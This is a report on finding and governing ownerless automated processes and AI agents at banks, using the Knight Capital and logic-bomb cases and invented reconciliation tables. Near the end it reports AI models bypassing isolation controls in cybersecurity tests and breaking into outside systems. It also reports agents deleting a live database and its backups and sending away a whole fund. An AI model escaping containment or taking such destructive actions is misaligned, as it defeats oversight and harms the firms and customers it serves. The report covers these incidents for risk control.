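# Orphaned automated processes and AI agents in financial institutions: finding them, reviewing them and answering to supervisors

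## How automated processes lose their owners

Banks, brokers and insurers run much of their daily business on automated processes, which are programs that send payments, price loans, reconcile accounts and file reports with little human supervision. The people who requested, built and understood these programs move on, but the programs stay in place. A process's owner is the named person responsible for its purpose, its permissions (its rights to read, change or trigger things in other systems), its decisions and its shutdown. An orphaned process is one that still runs, or still can run, though no current employee is responsible for it.

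The problem is decades older than AI, and it can be expensive. In 2012, a disused trading routine cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in one morning. AI agents have made the problem more pressing. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose its own steps and uses tools to carry them out, for example to send a payment or change a record.

### Orphaned, dormant and unapproved

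A dormant process is still enabled but has not run for some time. It may have an attentive owner. For example, a job that prepares year-end tax statements sits idle for eleven months, and the tax department knows all about it. A process can also be orphaned while it is still active, such as a script that moves a file every night. It is hard to tell from the outside whether an idle process is still needed. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports a security vendor's count in which about 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days, but that count could include healthy agents that run only once a quarter.

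An unapproved process (security staff often say "shadow") is one that nobody with authority agreed to. Its builder may maintain it carefully, but it never entered the inventory, the firm's list of its automated processes with their owners and purposes. When the builder leaves, the inventory therefore doesn't show that the process needs a new owner.

Suppliers and practitioners use "orphaned" and "ownerless" differently, so two teams in the same bank could count orphans and get very different totals. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* applies "orphaned" to an automated workflow without a valid owner, and Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) uses "ownerless" for agents whose creators have left. *Control 3.6*, part of a practitioner's framework for financial firms, applies "orphaned agent" to five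 conditions, including inactivity. Counting idle processes as orphans also confuses whether a process runs with whether anyone is responsible for it, and a firm needs to know both.

Several kinds of automated process in a bank can lose their owners, and AI agents are the newest. Scheduled jobs are programs that a timer starts, such as a nightly interest calculation. End-user computing tools are spreadsheets, macros and scripts that business staff build outside the IT department; a treasury desk may rely on one for its cash forecast without IT knowing about it. Software robots operate other programs through their screens as a clerk would, logging in and copying fields from one system to another. Trading algorithms decide when to place orders and how large to make them. Statistical models estimate quantities such as the chance that a borrower defaults. They usually run inside a larger process,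 so a model can lose its owner while the lending system around it keeps one.

### Why disabling a login does not stop the process

A firm's control over staff access starts with the personnel record. Google Cloud's guidance on service accounts describes the usual cycle, in which a firm creates an account for a new employee, changes it when they move department, and suspends or deletes it when they leave. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes the standard that automates this cycle by synchronising access rights with the human-resources system. Offboarding, the steps that end a leaver's access, covers the person but not what they built, such as an analyst's script that must collect a file at three every morning.

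1. The script cannot easily log in as the analyst, who will not be awake to type a password. So it gets a service account, a login that belongs to a piece of software. On Google Cloud such an account belongs to a project and has no link to any particular employee.
2. The script needs a credential, meaning whatever proves an identity to a system. The analyst creates a key and stores it on the server beside the script.
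3. The key needs a lifetime. Google Cloud lets service account keys last indefinitely by default, so that an expiring key does not interrupt operations.
4. The analyst resigns. The directory disables the analyst's own account the same day. The service account is not on the leaver's list, because it was never the analyst's.
5. At three the next morning the timer starts the script, the script presents its key, and the file server checks that the key is valid and that the account has permission. Nothing in that check concerns whether anyone still employed answers for the script. The file arrives as usual.

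The same pattern appears in software development. A deploy key lets a server fetch a program's code from one repository. According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, the key has no expiry date and stays active after its creator loses access to the repository, because GitHub attaches it to the repository, not the person. A deploy key with write access can do what an administrator can do in the repository.

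Other designs do tie the process to the person. The code-hosting service GitLab rejects a deploy key once an administrator has blocked the key's owner, until the firm unblocks that user or transfers the key to an active one, according to GitLab's *Deploy keys*. Microsoft's automated workflows can fail when they rely on connections tied to a departed employee's account. Personal AI assistants usually work within one employee's permissions and, according to The Hacker News' *Who Approved This Agent?* (2026), lose access when that employee does.

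Under this arrangement, work stops when the owner leaves. Few banks would accept salary payments failing because a clerk resigned, and Microsoft advises administrators to repair a broken workflow by naming a new co-owner. Engineers who care about reliability therefore have good reason to choose credentials that keep working after an employee leaves. Payments then continue, but without a failure there is no longer any sign that the owner has gone.

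Short-lived tokens don't prevent an unattended script from keeping its access for years. As an alternative to deploy keys, GitHub offers tokens that expire after an hour, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. But a program can use a private key to request a new token whenever it needs one, and that key belongs to an application, not to an individual user.

Leftover accounts are hard to remove when applications share them. Google Cloud warns that when several applications use one service account, retiring one application leaves it unclear whether the account is still needed, and the audit logs show which account acted but not which application used it. Accounts also gain permissions as developers add features, and people forget to revoke old ones. An administrator who suspects that an account is abandoned has to consider whether disabling it could break a running process. Help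 Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an article by a compliance-software vendor, describes the same difficulty with agents that share a token with other automations. It adds that OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, ranks improper offboarding as the top risk for non-human identities.

### Other ways to lose an owner

The personnel system records a resignation as a departure, but an internal transfer is easier to miss because the person keeps a valid login and may still answer questions for a few months. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* points out that an agent may inherit its creator's permissions and stay active after the creator changes position. The article also describes successful pilots in which a team uses an existing service account or key for an experiment, the experiment becomes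 part of daily operations, and the original token stays in force. By then the project team has dispersed, and the business may depend on the result.

A reorganisation can leave many processes without owners at once. If a process's recorded owner is a department, it loses that owner when the department is dissolved, but its access remains, as The Hacker News observes of AI agents. A merger adds a second set of systems and a second inventory, and the people who could explain the acquired firm's overnight jobs may be among those who take redundancy. A vendor's connection to the bank's data can stay open after the purchasing system shows the contract as ended, because the manager who closes the contract and the administrator who controls the connection work from different lists.

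Software that automatically replaces a departed owner can hide that a process has no one overseeing it. In Microsoft's identity system, each AI agent can have a sponsor, an employee who is accountable for it. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, unless a firm sets up notifications, a departing sponsor's agents pass to the sponsor's manager without anyone being told, and the agents keep their permissions. The register then shows a current employee's name, but if that employee does not know about the agent, it is effectively orphaned.

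### What goes besides a name

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the best-known account of the knowledge an organization loses when a program's builder leaves. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text is secondary. Naur called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of knowledge that lets a person do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory know three things that documents don't fully capture: which feature of the real world each part of the program corresponds to, why each part is as it is, and how the program should change when the world does.

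One of Naur's cases concerned a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team set out to extend it with the full annotated program text, extensive design notes and the original team's advice. In several major instances, the second team overlooked facilities that the notes discussed at length and proposed additions that would have wrecked the design. The original programmers spotted these problems at once and offered simple fixes. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but patches had made it useless.

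Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory, the understanding of how and why it works, breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results. The problem shows only when somebody needs the program changed or explained and nobody understands it well enough to do so. At a bank, this may happen when a payment format or sanctions rule changes, or when an examiner asks why the program treats one group of customers differently.

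Naur made a further claim that is too strong for much of the software banks abandon. It holds that nobody can revive a program's theory from documents alone, and that a new team would usually do better to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. Naur based this on two cases, both involving large programs, from personal experience or that of acquaintances, and granted that new programmers nearly always have some knowledge of the old theory. A competent programmer can read a forty-line script, and a language model can now describe one in seconds, but neither can recover a reason that nobody wrote down. If a reconciliation job skips every account number that begins with a 7, the code shows the rule but not whether it reflects a legal restriction, a workaround for a system no longer in use, or a mistake.

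A process can therefore lose its owner separately from the people who understand it. An analyst who has moved to another team still understands the old script, though it may have no owner. A manager who was assigned the script from a list of unowned items is its owner on paper but may know nothing about it.

### What AI agents add

A scheduled job does what its author wrote. Even if it holds far more permissions than it needs, it uses the same few every night, and the extra ones matter mainly if someone steals the credential or edits the code. South distinguishes AI agents from traditional software because an agent acts on decisions its model makes at run time instead of following rules fixed beforehand. An agent could therefore use any of its permissions on any run. If nobody reviews those permissions, nobody is checking the range of things the agent may decide to do, and its decisions also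 go unread.

An agent's access is often broad from the start. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that agents can inherit the permissions of whoever launches them, including privileges the employee collected over years for unrelated work. Access can also widen later without any change to the agent's code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. It recommends a fresh approval whenever that happens, but an orphaned agent has no owner to request one.

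Agents with few tools and a narrow task are not much harder to oversee than a scheduled job. The harder cases are agents with broad access and an open-ended instruction. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, worry about agents that keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. They want a named person behind every consequential decision, including standing instructions.

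### Who should notice, and where it matters most

Banks usually divide risk control among three lines of defence. The business units that run a process and profit from it form the first line and answer for its risks. Risk management and compliance staff form the second, setting standards and challenging the business. Internal audit, the third, checks the work of both and reports to the board. An orphaned process has nobody in the first line to answer for it, so risk staff have nobody to challenge, and an auditor may be the first to ask who owns it.

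An orphaned process carries higher stakes at a larger firm. A systemically important firm is one whose failure could damage the wider financial system. The BIS chapter *Global systemically important banks*, part of the global rulebook for banks, traces that danger to a bank's size, interconnectedness, complexity and global scope, and to the lack of substitutes for its services. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, publishes a yearly list of these banks. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) counted 29 banks on the latest list, with JPMorgan ranked highest. Banks on the list must hold extra capital. They also face higher supervisory expectations for risk governance and internal controls, according to *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (Financial Stability Board, 2025). An unowned process would count against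 a bank under those expectations.

### An invented example: the payment-repair agent

In this invented example, an analyst in a bank's payments department built an AI agent for payment repair. This is the work of fixing payments that the bank's systems reject, for instance because somebody mistyped the receiving bank's code. The agent reads each rejected payment and chooses whether to correct and resend it, return it to the sender or pass it to a clerk.

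An analyst left a bank 90 days ago, and the bank disabled the analyst's login that afternoon. The analyst's AI agent kept running because it uses a service account. It has 40 permissions and uses 6. The other 34 came with a role that the analyst copied from a colleague's project to save time. Most of the payments arrive, and nobody has complained. The agent makes 200 decisions a day, so if it runs every day, it has made 18,000 since anyone was responsible for it.

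## What unowned processes have cost financial firms

The most detailed public record of what abandoned code can cost a financial firm concerns Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers and exchanges, investigated the firm's failure on 1 August 2012. The facts come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

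### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight sent orders to the market through an automated router called SMARS, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded for each parent order, and stopped sending child orders when the total matched the order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the live servers, where other parts of the router could still call it. In 2005 the firm moved the share counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence so that another application could use it. The move disabled the counter for Power Peg, leaving it with no working stop. Nobody retested Power Peg, so the fault went unnoticed for seven years.

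On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Knight wrote new router code for the programme and meant it to replace the Power Peg code. The developers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would send the order to the exchange's programme if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if the server still had the old code.

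Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, Knight's staff received 97 e-mails that could have warned them of the problem. An internal system began sending them at about 8:01, when the router started processing orders for pre-market trading. The e-mails referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the people on the mailing list generally did not review them.

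When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent out child orders in rapid succession with nothing to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were already full, but the router never received that information. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

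Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions and had trouble meeting the minimum capital requirement for brokers. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

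Senior staff at Knight noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up at the opening. It was in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm could not match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new position had come from.

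The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The Power Peg code on those servers then began to respond to the flag as well, and the losses grew faster. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### What the market access rule required

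The SEC brought its case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule it had adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for themselves or for customers. Most of it took effect in July 2011, about a year before Knight's failure.

| Part of the rule | What a broker had to have | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Subsection (b) | A documented system of controls and supervisory procedures, reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access | Insufficient controls over new code and over old code left on servers; no adequate procedures for handling an incident; an incomplete written description of controls |
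| Subsection (c) | Controls that systematically prevent erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits | No adequate check on orders leaving the router; no firm-wide capital limit that could block an order |
| Subsection (e) | A review of the controls at least once a year, and a yearly certificate from the chief executive | Reviews that overlooked a possible router malfunction; a certificate that Knight had "processes" in place, which did not state that its controls complied |

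The SEC found that Knight lacked controls to prevent code it no longer used from being activated on servers connected to the market. The firm also had no written protocol for reusing parts of old code, such as a requirement to retest afterwards, and the SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Knight's periodic reviews had never considered whether unused code on its servers needed controls.

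The rule, as the SEC described it in the order, has no provision specifically about disused code. The SEC based these findings on the general duty in subsection (b) to manage the risks of market access. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to infer its scope from the order. WilmerHale thought the findings on old code, retesting and second checks resembled a separate regulation on market systems that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. A broker that read only the market access rule in 2011 might reasonably have missed that it covered retired functions.

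Much of the case against Knight concerned missing controls rather than the age of the code. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the excess orders whatever their cause, and so would a capital limit that actually blocked trades. The SEC also thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Power Peg started the losses, and they reached $460 million because nothing stopped the trading automatically.

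Knight's reviews had mostly checked that the controls on its list existed and worked as intended, not whether any were missing. An earlier, much less costly accident had given the firm a reason to look further. In October 2011, one trading desk was still using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added a line to a checklist, but the SEC criticised it for not asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

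Knight paid $12 million to settle, a little under 3% of its trading loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. By then Knight's parent company had merged with GETCO to form KCG Holdings.

### Was Power Peg an orphaned process?

Power Peg was dormant, since it had not run for nine years but could still be switched on. It is harder to establish whether it was orphaned. The SEC did not find that the people who built it had left, and it made no finding about who, if anyone, was responsible for it. It found that Knight "elected to leave" the code on its servers in 2003, which describes a choice by the firm. Knight's developers in 2012 also knew that Power Peg existed, because they planned to delete it and reused its flag. The SEC blamed missing controls over disused code, which a firm can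 lack even if all its original programmers still work there.

An owner responsible for Power Peg's shutdown might have had the code deleted in 2003. The developers who moved the counter in 2005 could have asked the owner what else depended on it. An owner might also have recognised the name "Power Peg" in an e-mail at 8:01 and wondered why a function retired nine years earlier was producing errors. But an owner would not necessarily have prevented the loss, because the technician's mistake with the eighth server was an ordinary slip and the missing order limits were a weakness of the whole router, which was in daily use.

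The attempted repair comes closest to the loss of understanding that Naur described. Removing the new release was the wrong response because the flag had a different function in the old code, though removal is a sensible reaction when trouble starts on the day a release goes live. The people making the repair evidently did not have the flag's old function in mind. The order does not show whether they had never known it or could not recall it under pressure.

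Two features of the case limit how far its lessons apply to AI agents. First, Power Peg made no judgements. It repeated one action so fast that the error was visible on a screen within minutes, whereas an agent that wrongly returned a few payments a day would be harder to notice. Second, Power Peg had no login of its own. It sat inside a router that needed access to the exchanges, so someone checking the router's permissions would have found nothing wrong.

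The Knight case is therefore good evidence of how much damage old, untested code can do when it can still send orders to the market, but weak evidence about staff turnover.

### Code that insiders left behind on purpose

In each of two American criminal cases, the code's author had certainly left, because the author had planted the code to do harm after leaving.

Roger Duronio was a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, with access to its entire computer network. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002), he built a logic bomb, which is code that waits for a set time or condition before it does damage, between November 2001 and February 2002. He placed it on about 1,000 of the roughly 1,500 networked computers in the firm's branch offices, and resigned on 22 February 2002.

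The program began deleting files on those machines at 9:30 a.m. on 4 March, ten days after the resignation. PaineWebber spent more than $3 million assessing and repairing the damage. According to trial testimony summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006), Duronio acted because he had received a bonus of $32,500 when he expected $50,000. He had also bought options that would pay out if the share price of the parent company, UBS, fell, but the price held steady and the options became worthless.

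A jury convicted Duronio of securities fraud and computer fraud in July 2006. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to pay the firm $3.1 million in restitution. His lawyers had argued that a colleague was responsible, but the prosecution's expert witness traced the code to Duronio's user account, and there was a direct link to his home computer. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld both the conviction and the sentence in *USA v. Duronio* (2009).

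The Fannie Mae case ended before any damage occurred. Rajendrasinh Makwana was a contract engineer who worked on the network of almost 5,000 servers at Fannie Mae, the US mortgage finance company. The company dismissed him on 24 October 2008 for changing server settings without a supervisor's permission. He was told at about 1 p.m., but the procurement department did not block his computer access at that time, according to the FBI complaint as reported by the property news service Inman (2009).

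That same day Makwana transmitted a malicious script to the servers, set to spread through the network on 31 January 2009 and destroy all data, including financial and mortgage records. A senior engineer found it hidden inside a routine program on 29 October, about three months before it was due to run. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010) reports that Makwana was convicted in October 2010 and sentenced to 41 months that December. In the complaint, Fannie Mae's engineers estimated that the script would have cost millions of dollars and reduced or halted operations for at least a week. That figure is a forecast by the intended victim, so it deserves less weight than PaineWebber's actual repair bill.

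In the literal sense, the destructive program at PaineWebber was an orphaned process for ten days. Disabling Duronio's login on the day he resigned would not have helped, because the program was already on the branch computers. At Fannie Mae, removing Makwana's access faster might have been enough, but this is uncertain because the Justice Department's release gives the day he sent the script and not the hour.

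Sabotage and neglect nevertheless call for different defences. A saboteur hides the code, so an inventory that relies on builders to declare what they have built will never include it. Fannie Mae's engineer found the script inside a legitimate program on the servers. A firm can protect itself against a hostile leaver by cutting access at the moment of dismissal, having a second person approve changes to live systems, and examining what the leaver altered in the final weeks. Those steps would do little about a useful agent whose builder left on good terms. Somebody has to take over that agent or shut it down.

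Neglected code can also become dangerous after its author has stopped working on it. Duronio's program did what he intended on the date he chose. Power Peg, by contrast, began as a legitimate function with a working stop and became dangerous because Knight later changed the software around it, so a thorough check of the code in 2003 would have found nothing wrong.

The authorities also treated the firms differently. PaineWebber and Fannie Mae were victims of a crime, and a court ordered Duronio to repay PaineWebber. Knight was the respondent in a regulatory case and had no offender to pursue for the $460 million it lost. That loss was about 150 times PaineWebber's, but three cases that came to light through prosecutors and regulators cannot show which kind of failure is more common or usually costs more.

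### Losses from AI agents

Two searches of news coverage from June to December 2026 found no documented loss at a financial firm from an AI agent without an owner. The searches did not cover 2025 or the first months of 2026, so an earlier case could exist.

There are many opportunities for such a loss. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported in November that banks were restricting their agents after an incident that July. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Hindustan Times' version of the story, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, cited Reuters' sources as saying that no bank had yet had such an incident. It also reported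 that all the major US banks now use agents, in areas that include payments and wealth management.

That assurance came from anonymous sources and covered only agents that break out of their restrictions. An orphaned agent can make poor decisions for months while staying within the permissions the bank granted it.

Banks may also be poorly placed to report such failures. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a survey of 230 US banking professionals from the first half of 2026 by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and information. Asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline overstates the result because it adds those who chose kill switches and treats a bank's weakest area as something it lacks altogether. Still, if more than a third of respondents consider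 reporting their bank's weakest area, the absence of reported losses is little evidence that none occurred.

Some losses are also harder to trace to their cause. Knight's failure visibly moved share prices across the market. If the hypothetical payment-repair agent sent one payment in a hundred to the wrong place, its 18,000 unreviewed decisions would include 180 mistakes. These would probably reach the bank as customer complaints and correction costs, handled by different clerks in different weeks. Unless somebody connected them to the agent, the bank's loss records would not show an AI failure. The lack of reported losses may therefore be misleading, but it is not a reason to assume large hidden losses. It is just as possible that most agents now in use are too new for many of their builders to have moved on.

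Elsewhere, agents have lost money and data even when people were responsible for them. In February 2026 a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger and sent its entire holdings, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier and instructed it to make no mistakes. At PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, an agent working on an assigned task deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning*.

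Neither agent belonged to a financial firm, but the two cases help show how much ownership can achieve. Each agent had someone responsible for it, and the error was over before that person could step in. Knight's senior staff had 45 minutes and could see the numbers, but still could not stop the router in time. A named owner can remove permissions a process does not need and set limits before anything goes wrong, but those limits have to work without waiting for the owner to act.

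Some losses will never appear in a financial firm's accounts because the customer bears them. Finder compared the terms of five platforms that let retail customers use AI trading agents, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that each leaves the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood also states in its terms that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents customers connect. If a customer set up such an agent, forgot about it and lost money on its trades, the brokerage would have no loss to report.

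## Finding the processes that nobody owns

An orphaned process can run for years without causing a loss that anyone notices, so a bank has to search for it. The bank first asks its managers what they run and then searches its systems independently. It compares the managers' answers and the search results with personnel records, and ranks whatever has no clear owner by the damage it could do. Safety is the main reason to search, but examiners also expect a complete inventory of agents, according to *Control 3.6*.

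### Asking managers

Each manager lists the automated processes their team depends on. An entry needs to include the process's purpose, the system it runs on, the account it uses, how often it runs, and the name of someone who can explain it. The purpose is the most important of these, because the bank cannot find it by searching its systems.

The bank should ask managers to list their automated processes before it searches its systems for them. A manager who receives a finished list is likely to approve it without much thought, and the bank then has one list instead of two independent ones.

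Managers' declarations leave out some automated processes. A clerk may not think of a macro as an automated process, and a team that expects a declaration to bring paperwork has a reason not to make one. The present manager is also least likely to know about a process whose builder left years ago, and these are the processes the bank most needs to find.

### Searching the systems

The identity directory, a firm's central register of logins, is a sensible place to start. It lists service accounts and registered applications, and an administrator can pick out those whose creator's login is now disabled. Software that does not log in through the directory will not appear there. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 third-party products with built-in AI that sat outside single sign-on, the arrangement that gives staff one company login for many services.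 A directory search would also have missed Knight's Power Peg, because it had no login of its own. Finding that kind of code requires reviewing the programs on each server and the settings that switch old functions on.

Job schedulers list each job's command, timetable and last run. Large banks usually have a central scheduler, but individual servers and desktop computers have their own, and an analyst's script is more likely to be scheduled there. Searching the schedulers on every machine will still miss processes triggered by an event, such as the arrival of an e-mail.

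Cloud platforms can produce lists of programs, keys and service accounts, but only for the cloud accounts the bank knows it has. Purchase records and expense claims may reveal others, such as a subscription a team bought on a company card.

API logs record the requests that programs send to one another, so they can reveal a process that appears on no other list, but only if it made a request in the period the logs cover. Thirty days of logs will miss a quarterly job about two times in three, and finding a year-end job needs at least twelve months of logs. Logs may also not show whether a request came from software or a member of staff. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a press release from a nonprofit that promotes cloud security, reports that 68% of organisations have this difficulty.

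Several companies sell tools that search many platforms at once. These tools save a lot of work, but they search only the platforms the bank has connected to them, and their results depend on what each maker counts as an orphan.

### What Microsoft's ownerless-agent report covers

Some platforms now have a built-in report of agents without owners. In late August 2025, Microsoft began adding a "Missing an Owner" tab to the list of agents in its workplace software. The tab shows administrators the agents whose creators have left.

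According to Microsoft's documentation, the report covers agents that their creators shared with colleagues, so it omits any that an analyst built and kept private. The count changes when an administrator permanently deletes a user, so a firm that disables a leaver's login and deletes the account months later may not see that person's agents in the report until then. Administrators can export the list to a spreadsheet, but if the export takes a minute, the file holds only the data gathered up to that point. A large bank could therefore reconcile its records against an incomplete list without realising it.

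Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry* explains that Microsoft's own agents and those built in Copilot Studio, one of its agent-building tools, enter the register automatically. The overview page also counts agents on outside platforms if the bank has connected them. It counts unfinished drafts only if they come from Copilot Studio, and Microsoft warns of small mismatches between the systems that supply the page's numbers.

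Transfers to a departed sponsor's manager happen silently, but administrators can also reassign agents deliberately. One Microsoft tool finds ownerless agents made with its Agent Builder and transfers them in bulk to the former owner's manager. For now this happens only when an administrator starts it, according to Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions*. The ownerless count then falls, whether or not any manager has looked at the agents. The count can also include agents that someone is accountable for, because Microsoft requires a sponsor for every new agent identity, and an agent without a listed owner may still have one.

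*Control 3.6* treats Microsoft's ownerless count as one of ten warning signs. The others include a disabled builder's account, a broken connection to another system, and an agent missing from the firm's own register. Under the framework, firms should merge all ten into one list. All ten signs depend on Microsoft's products, so a payments job on a mainframe would trigger none of them.

A search that finds no orphans needs testing. The known faults listed in the same framework's *Troubleshooting — Control 2.26* include an orphan search that returns an empty or outdated result and a quarterly access review that leaves out agents. A bank can create a harmless test agent, assign it to a disabled login and see whether the search finds it.

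### Comparing the lists with personnel records

The bank now has two lists that describe many of the same processes under different names. A manager may write "the morning cash file" where the scheduler has a string of letters and digits. Matching entries by the account a process uses and the machine it runs on is more reliable than matching them by name.

The bank then checks every person named on either list against records of people who have left or changed jobs. *Control 3.6* describes a manual version for firms on Microsoft's government cloud, where the automated tools may be unavailable. Each quarter the firm compares its agent register with a list of people who left in the previous 90 days, with all disabled logins, and with a list of who built each agent or owns the environment it runs in. Two officers sign a worksheet recording whether the firm reassigned, archived or deleted each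 orphaned agent it found.

A 90-day window suits a firm that has already cleaned up once. In a first search, it would miss someone who built a process and left four years ago, unless that person's disabled login still exists, so the first comparison should go back as far as the records allow. A list of leavers also omits employees who moved to another department, so the bank needs a separate list of transfers. Contractors may appear only in procurement records. At Fannie Mae, the procurement department had to block Makwana's access.

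A match shows only that a process may be orphaned. A colleague may have taken it over without updating the record, so somebody has to ask. Matching on employee numbers instead of names avoids a common false alarm, in which a person who changed surname looks like a leaver.

### An invented reconciliation

Suppose a bank's operations division has asked its managers and searched its systems, with these results:

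| Kind of process | Declared by managers | Found by search | On both lists | Found but not declared | Declared but not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | 120 | 170 | 112 | 58 | 8 |
| End-user computing tools | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Software robots | 25 | 28 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| AI agents | 15 | 47 | 13 | 34 | 2 |
| Total | 220 | 290 | 179 | 111 | 41 |

The search found 111 processes that nobody had declared and missed 41 that managers had, so 152 processes appear on only one of the two lists. The totals, 220 declared and 290 found, differ by only 70 because the discrepancies partly cancel out. The bank therefore has to compare the lists entry by entry.

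Managers had declared only 13 of the 47 agents the search found. But the search missed half of the spreadsheets and macros that managers declared, because a macro inside a file on a shared drive has no login or schedule to detect.

The two lists contain 331 different processes. The bank next checks the person recorded against each one:

| Where the process appeared | Same job | Changed job | Left the bank | No name recorded | Total |
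|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 160 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 179 |
| Search only | 52 | 14 | 27 | 18 | 111 |
| Managers' list only | 36 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 41 |
| Total | 248 | 28 | 37 | 18 | 331 |

That leaves 83 processes whose recorded person has moved, left or never existed. Managers declared ten of them under leavers' names, presumably because they remembered who built each process but never asked who looks after it now. After some phone calls, the bank learns that successors have taken over 31. The other 52 are orphans, about 16% of everything on the two lists.

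The bank should rank these 52 processes by what they can do. Those that can move money or change customer records without anyone's approval come first, followed by those that can send confidential data outside the bank. *Control 3.6* makes a related distinction, allowing seven days to deal with an enterprise-wide agent that has no owner and 30 days for one that is merely inactive.

An agent's listed permissions may understate its reach. Help Net Security, reporting a study by the security company Arrakis, describes some agents that were connected to services not listed for them. Others could hand a task to a second agent, which then worked under the second agent's credentials.

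Four of the 52 orphans, and one false alarm, show how the ranking works:

| Priority | Process | Personnel record | Last run | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment-repair agent | Builder left 90 days ago | Today | Correct, resend or return customers' payments |
| 2 | Refund agent | Builder left a year ago | Seven months ago | Send refunds; a web request from outside can start it |
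| 3 | Cash-forecast spreadsheet | Builder changed job | This morning | Moves no money, but staff use it to decide how much to borrow |
| 4 | Branch opening-hours script | No name recorded | Last night | Copy one public file |
| None | Year-end tax statements | Tax department confirms an owner | Eleven months ago | Prepare statements for customers |

The refund agent has been idle for seven months but comes second because an outsider might be able to start it. The tax job has been idle longest and needs only its ordinary reviews. If the bank had sorted these five by idle time, the tax job would have come first and the payment-repair agent last.

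### How common the problem is

The available figures do not give a sound estimate for banks. Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks and measured idleness from each agent's last recorded run. It found that 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start in response to a request from outside the organisation sent to an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts a program without verifying who sent the request.

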